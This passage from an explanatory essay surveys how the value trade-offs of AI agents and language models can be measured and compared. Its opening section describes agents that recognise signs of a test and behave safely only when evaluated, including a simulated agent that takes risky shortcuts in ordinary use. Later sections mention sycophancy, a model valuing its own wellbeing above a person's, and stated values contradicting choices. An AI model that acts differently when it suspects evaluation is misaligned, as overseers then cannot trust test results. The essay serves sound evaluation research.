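- The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on signs of a test, such as the wording or format of the questions.
- Two of the possible agents act identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record depends only on what the tester does and on how likely the agent is to respond in each way. Both are the same for the two agents, so every possible record is equally likely from either. No method of analysing the records can tell the agents apart, and repeating the same tests won't help.

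The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. If A and B never make mistakes, they satisfy it in any test that offers only ten-minute shortcuts, even if neither recognises the test. Offering a five-minute shortcut would distinguish A from B, but an agent that recognises the test can also change its response to that offer.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to reach a goal without falling into lava. Guardrails were always present in tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoided the lava. Another avoided it when it saw guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. In tests, both failed about 0.01% of the time. In ordinary use, the careful agent failed 0.02% of the time and the other 48%. Santos-Grueiro also showed that a small language model can behave differently depending on whether it sees signs of a test.

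The theorem doesn't imply that an agent that passes a test is deceiving anyone. An agent might respond to signs of a test only because it has learned to rely on some irrelevant detail, and the test record may not show whether this was accident or strategy. Santos-Grueiro also doesn't claim that testing is useless. Tests can still find failures and measure how an agent behaves in the conditions tested. A tester who has good reason to think that an agent is too simple to respond to signs of a test may again be able to infer its values from its behaviour.

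How much an agent's behaviour can change depends on how well it can recognise a test. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that

largest change in the probability of any set of actions ≤ √(2 × information)

where the information is the number of nats that the available signs provide about whether this is a test. If they provide none, the agent's behaviour must be the same in both. Suppose instead that an agent can guess correctly 60% of the time, whether or not it is in a test. That is only 0.02 nats, but it allows a change of 20 percentage points.

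A takes the five-minute shortcut 73% of the time in a test, so A might take it anywhere between 53% and 93% of the time in ordinary use. With β still at 1, A's ratio could then be anything from 2.4 to 4.9. That range is too wide to show agreement to within 20%, even if the tester measured A's behaviour in the test perfectly.

The tester can narrow the range by making tests harder to recognise, for example by mixing the test offers in with real deliveries. The tester can't easily know how well this has worked. If a computer program can tell the test offers from the real ones, the agent may be able to as well. Even if the program fails, the agent may still be able to tell them apart from something the program missed.

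The tester can also change a suspected sign and keep the offer the same. If B takes five-minute shortcuts 73% of the time when it can see the camera and 12% of the time when it can't, the camera is affecting its choices. If the rates are the same, the tester has ruled out the camera but not the signs they haven't thought of. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends also looking at the agent's internal computations, which may differ between two agents that behave identically when tested, but doesn't claim that current methods for this can guarantee an answer.

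## What comparisons of language models have found

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are in some ways easier to test than people or robots because a tester can ask a model thousands of questions, change one word and ask them all again. Several groups have compared models this way, but most ranked values instead of measuring trade-off ratios.

### Truth and kindness

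Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted explicit weights using a task that Erica Yoon and colleagues designed in 2020 for people. In the task, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks a speaker how it tasted. The language model is given the speaker's true rating out of five stars and picks what the speaker would say from eight remarks: four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

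The formula is a logit model with eight options. The probability of a remark is proportional to

exp(α × (weight 1 × information + weight 2 × kindness + weight 3 × appearance))

where α is the choice consistency (β in earlier sections) and the weights add up to 1. The features are:

- *Information*: the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true number of stars.
- *Kindness*: the number of stars that the listener will, on average, think the speaker gave.
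- *Appearance*: the logarithm of the probability that the listener credits the speaker with a particular balance between informing and being kind. This balance, φ, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), and the researchers estimated it along with the weights.

Suppose a cake deserves two stars. If the speaker calls it "good", the listener has a 10% chance of guessing two stars, and guesses four stars on average. If the speaker calls it "not amazing", the chance is 40% and the average guess is 2.5 stars. "Not amazing" therefore scores ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 higher than "good" on information and 1.5 lower on kindness. Leaving appearance aside, a speaker with weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness scores "not amazing" 0.23 higher than "good" overall. A speaker with those weights reversed scores it 0.35 lower. With α = 4 and only these two remarks available, the first speaker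 would say "not amazing" 72% of the time and the second 20%.

Two models might also choose different remarks because they take "good" to mean different things. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each model, for every number of stars, whether the speaker thought the cake was "good", "not amazing" and so on, and put the answers into the formula. This is the same precaution as asking robot L how much damage it expects.

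Because the weights add up to 1, the fit can estimate them separately from α. The average α was 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. If an Anthropic model and a Google model had these average α values and identical weights, the Google model's raw coefficients would be about 1.8 times as large.

### Reasoning, prompts and training

Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, projected a balance tilted more towards information than models that answered at once. On average, φ was 0.23 higher with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 higher with a medium one.

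It isn't clear that reasoning caused this, because the models that reasoned were different from the ones that answered at once. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o with o4-mini, and the models in each pair may differ in many other ways. Only the comparison of small and medium reasoning budgets used the same model, and it found no significant difference.

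Prompts had a clearer effect. When the researchers told models to give accurate feedback rather than make someone feel good, the weight on information and φ both rose. When told to make the person feel good instead, the models put less weight on information and more on appearance, and φ fell, but the weight on kindness stayed low. Under the formula, this means the models favoured remarks that made the speaker look kind over remarks that would leave the listener with a high opinion of the cake. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy, though they haven't yet tested it on models deliberately trained to flatter.

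A fitted weight therefore describes a model together with its instructions. If two models agree under one prompt, they may not agree under another.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with every combination of two sets of feedback and two training methods, which made eight versions. Most of the change in the weights the models put on values came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than feedback that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama whichever feedback it received. The same training left the two models with different trade-offs, so a tester can't assume that models trained on the same data weigh their values alike.

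### Comparing the weights with people's

Yoon and colleagues asked people to be informative, kind, or both. People who tried to be both often described bad work indirectly, for instance by calling a terrible cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues use the study's estimates as a human baseline.

| People's goal | Projected balance (φ) | Weight on appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
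| Kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The same goals shifted the language models much further than they shifted people. The directions and rough sizes of these shifts can reasonably be compared, but the weights aren't on the same scale. People rated the cakes from 0 to 3 hearts, while the models used 1 to 5 stars. Going from the worst cake to the best therefore adds three hearts or four stars, so someone who cared equally about that improvement in both versions would have a weight per star three-quarters as large as their weight per heart. The information feature also changes, since it is harder to guess one of five ratings than one of four. The formula for people also included a small penalty for longer remarks, which Murthy and colleagues left out for the models.

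Comparisons between models are safer because all the models had the same stars and remarks, but they still call for caution. The formula's fitted weights predicted new answers with an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, so they capture part of what determines the answers, but far from all of it. The answers for each star rating came from 13 stories with ten combinations of names, and the intervals treat these near-copies as independent. The researchers also tested for differences without setting an equivalence margin, so none of their results shows that two models are alike.

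### Exchange rates between outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (2025) cites several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models chose rationally in small tasks, such as a handful of budget decisions like those economists give people. But those models are now old, and rational choices don't show that models agree with each other, just as they didn't show that Andreoni and Miller's subjects agreed.

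*Utility Engineering* used simpler questions on a larger scale. It repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. It then fitted Thurstone's version of random utility, in which each outcome's value follows a bell curve around an average.

To get exchange rates, it asked about different quantities of the same thing and fitted a curve to the utilities:

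utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

Here a is how much the quantity matters and b is the utility of a single unit. Amounts of two things have equal value when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These trade-off ratios are easy to misread. If lives in two countries have the same a, one life in the favoured country equals exp(gap in b / a) lives in the other. A ratio of ten could come from a gap of 2.3 with a = 1, or from a gap of 0.23 with a = 0.1. When a = 0.1, the number of lives barely affects the model's choices. If every outcome's utility had a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose to save ten people rather than one person from the same country only 56% of the time. An extreme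 ratio can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one country or that the number of lives has little effect on its choices. *Utility Engineering* dropped cases where the curve fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well.

If a, the coefficient on ln(N), differs between the two things, there is no single exchange rate. Suppose N units of the first are worth ln(N) and N units of the second are worth 1.2 × ln(N) + 1. One unit of the second is then worth about 2.7 units of the first, but 100 units of the second are worth about 680 of the first, or 6.8 each. Two testers who used different quantities would therefore report different ratios for the same model.

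*Utility Engineering* compared models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. More capable models had more similar utilities. This is evidence that they broadly agree about which outcomes are good and bad, but not that they trade them off alike. For example, if A assigns utilities of 1 and −4 to one minute saved and one unit of damage, and B assigns 1 and −7, their cosine similarity is 0.995, although their ratios differ by a factor of 1.75.

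The study's questions about money and time were closer to the ladder described earlier. Models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months, and a fitted curve gave the indifference point for each delay. GPT-4o's discounting was hyperbolic, as people's often is, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed discount factor.

### Rankings of values

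Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values in more than 20 models using 3,000 dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has faked its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that supported it. Each time a model chose an action, the researchers counted a win for that action's values over the values on the other side. They then converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

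All the companies' leading models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Their rankings of care differed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 put it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference to its rankings, which is consistent with the comparison of small and medium reasoning budgets in the polite-speech task.

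A ranking of values by priority depends on how much of each value is at stake. The table shows whether speed or care for parcels would rank first, based on the delivery robots' choices.

| Shortcuts in the test (one unit of damage each) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Save 10 minutes | Speed | Speed |
| Save 5 minutes | Speed | Care |
| Save 3 minutes | Care | Care |

If two models rank values differently on the same dilemmas, and noise can't explain the difference, they probably weigh those values differently. But they may produce the same ranking only because the dilemmas were lopsided. Every leading model may have put privacy near the top because the dilemmas tended to set serious breaches of privacy against modest benefits.

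Models' rankings of values also vary with whom an action affects. Chiu and colleagues split the rankings by whether an action affected people or other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when people were affected, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, covered far more values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that bring each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. They tested five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Using a rubric written by Claude 4 Opus, they scored each answer from 0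 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

Of 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them. In scenarios with high disagreement, Claude models most often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. For some values, such as business effectiveness, one model expressed them 4.5 times as often as another, with no clear pattern by company.

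These counts are good evidence that the models differ, but the researchers designed every scenario to force a trade-off and counted the values each model expressed only where the models disagreed strongly. The counts therefore don't measure how often two models would disagree in ordinary use, or how much of one value either would give up for another. Some differences also come from outside the model itself. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about biology questions mainly because Anthropic had put a separate safety filter on Opus, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

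Random pairs of values may also not conflict deeply. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) instead takes its 12 pairs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle so that those with opposing motives, such as power and universalism, are on opposite sides.

For Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, real life supplied the conflicts. They collected 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values into four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose, and calculated how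 often each value won against each of the others:

winning rate of i over j = (times the model chose i over j) / (dilemmas that set i against j)

All three models favoured growth over benevolence across the forums. Because the dilemmas are real, this finding is more relevant to the advice people get. But the stakes vary from post to post, so we can't tell from a winning rate how much connection a model would give up for a given amount of growth. All three models could have the same winning rate and very different trade-off ratios.

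### Values labelled by a model

All three studies used a language model to label the values that an option or an answer expressed. Chiu and colleagues had people check the labels on 150 dilemmas. The checkers' average rating for how well a value supported its action was 4.25 out of 5. Chen and colleagues checked 800 labels themselves and accepted 92%.

Random labelling errors make models look more alike. If 10% of labels credit the loser with the win, win rates of 80% and 60% will appear as 74% and 58%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

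In the dilemma studies, the labels describe the options, so every model faces the same labels. A wrong label changes what a difference between two models means, but it can't favour one model because of its style. Zhang and colleagues' scores instead describe each model's written answer, so a judge might respond to tone or length. The rubric also came from one of the models under test.

In the same study, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as a problem, and o3 flagged 36%. A tester who used just one judge could easily mistake its interpretation of the rules for a fact about the models being tested.

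### Order, wording and language

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. In *Utility Engineering*, when two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that letter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it always answered "A", but it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

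*Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when a question forces a choice. In support, it found that utilities fitted the answers much better after averaging over both orders. A model with a fixed bias towards "A" and very little noise would behave the same way, since the bias would decide every close case. Either way, the average over both orders is 50% for a range of offers. Offers inside that range all produce the same answers and reveal nothing about the exact ratio, so the usual advice about where to put questions changes, and the tester needs offers near the edges of the range.

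Order bias matters less when options are further apart. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options in their Reddit dilemmas, and about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same. Order is therefore unlikely to explain a strong preference for growth, though it could explain a difference of a few points between two models.

Some evidence also suggests that wording often makes little difference. *Utility Engineering* varied the phrasing, punctuation, option labels and language of its questions, and put some of them after long passages of unrelated code. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. However, a high correlation across many outcomes can hide a change in a particular ratio, just as a high cosine similarity can.

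The same applies to *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For a one-letter answer, doubling the temperature halves the log odds, which halves β and leaves the indifference point unchanged. *Utility Engineering* found correlations above 0.99 between average utilities at different temperatures. At temperature zero, a model normally repeats its answer, so asking an identical question again adds no evidence.

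The language of a dilemma can matter a great deal for smaller models. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote 14,400 dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as the rule of law and harmony, and translated them into five other languages. In each dilemma, one option upholds the value and the other sacrifices it, often for personal or short-term gain. The table shows how strongly four open models agreed with the option upholding the value, apparently on a scale up to 100.

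| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral has the lowest score of the four in Chinese and the highest in Russian, so testing in only one of these languages would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing in only the other. Mistral was trained mainly on English text, so it may have misunderstood some of the Chinese dilemmas rather than changed its values. Most of the other scores are close to 90, which suggests that the choices were too lopsided to reveal much about how these models differ.

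### What models say and what they do

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, and compared the resulting rankings with those implied by the models' choices in dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Privacy ranked 14th out of 16 in both models' direct answers, but first in their dilemma choices.

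This is a strong reason not to rely on asking about values in the abstract, but it doesn't prove that the models misreport their values. The same trade-off ratios could produce both rankings, because a dilemma specifies how much of each value is at stake and a question like "Privacy or care?" doesn't.

*Utility Engineering* found more agreement when the questions were concrete. It estimated a model's utilities from choices between two outcomes, then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which suggests that answers to simple choices partly predict answers in another format.

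However, no model in these experiments had to carry out an action such as saving a painting. Chiu and colleagues call the choices in their dilemmas revealed preferences because the models choose an action, but the models only say which action they would take. Zhang and colleagues' requests come closest to real behaviour, since chatbots do write paragraphs or refuse to. Even these requests don't show what a model would do if it could send emails, spend money or delete files. A model might act differently with those abilities because it notices different things, has more options or recognises a test. A tester who wants to know how models act should therefore give them tasks in which they can take such actions.

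### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose a delivery company uses language model P to choose routes and wants to know whether a cheaper model, Q, would make the same trade-off between promptness and care for customers' property. It measures promptness by minutes saved and care by parcels dented.

1. **Choose the margin.** The company decides that a 20% difference in trade-off ratios wouldn't affect its business. It writes down this margin and the rest of the plan before testing.
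2. **Run a pilot.** Each model chooses between the main road and a shortcut that dents one parcel and saves 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 minutes. With ten stories, and each route listed first half the time, this takes 120 choices per model. If a model refuses every shortcut, it may be following a prohibition, and there is no ratio to compare. If it follows the order of the list at several rates, the main test needs rates on both sides of that range. Suppose instead that both models switch at around 4 minutes.
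3. **Run the main test.** The company writes 60 new stories, which differ in details such as the town and the time of day. Both models get every story with shortcuts that save 2, 3, 5 and 6 minutes, in both orders, which makes 480 choices each. They choose by operating a copy of the company's dispatch software, under the instructions and temperature that they would have at work. Half the stories mention the dented parcel, and half say that every parcel but one arrives undamaged.
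4. **Add control probes.** In 30 further trials, one route is slower and also dents a parcel. If a model ever chooses it, the company looks for a fault in the prompts or the software before going on.
5. **Check the wording.** If either model's ratio differs by a factor of more than 1.2 between the two wordings, the company stops, because it can't describe that model with a single ratio. A model that wording doesn't affect would fail this check about 3% of the time.
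6. **Compare the ratios.** The company fits a logit model to each model's choices, with a term for the order, and divides Q's ratio by P's. To get a 90% interval, it resamples whole stories, keeping both models' answers to a story together.

The number of choices needed depends on how consistent the models are. If each takes 30% of the three-minute shortcuts and 70% of the five-minute ones, and all the answers are independent, about 263 choices from each give an 80% chance of showing that identical models agree. But answers to the same story tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.1, eight answers per story increase the variance by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, which raises the number to about 447. If the pilot shows that the models are only half as consistent, the company needs about three times as many choices.

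Here is a possible set of results, in which the order of the routes made no difference.

| Minutes saved | P takes the shortcut (out of 120) | Q takes the shortcut (out of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 16 |
| 3 | 36 | 31 |
| 5 | 84 | 78 |
| 6 | 101 | 97 |

P's ratio is 4.0 and Q's is about 4.3. If resampling confirms that similarity within stories increases the variance by 1.7, the 90% interval for Q's ratio divided by P's is 0.97 to 1.17. The company compares this interval with the margin of 0.83 to 1.2. The table also shows what the company would decide if the estimate were different but equally precise.

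| Q's ratio divided by P's | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.97 to 1.17 | The models agree to within 20% |
| 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 | Undecided |
| 1.35 | 1.23 to 1.49 | The models differ by more than 20% |

If the result is inconclusive, the company should plan a larger test and start again, since adding stories until the interval fits would raise the error rate. It should also repeat the test if it changes either model's instructions, since a prompt can change how a model weighs its values by more than the difference the company was testing for.
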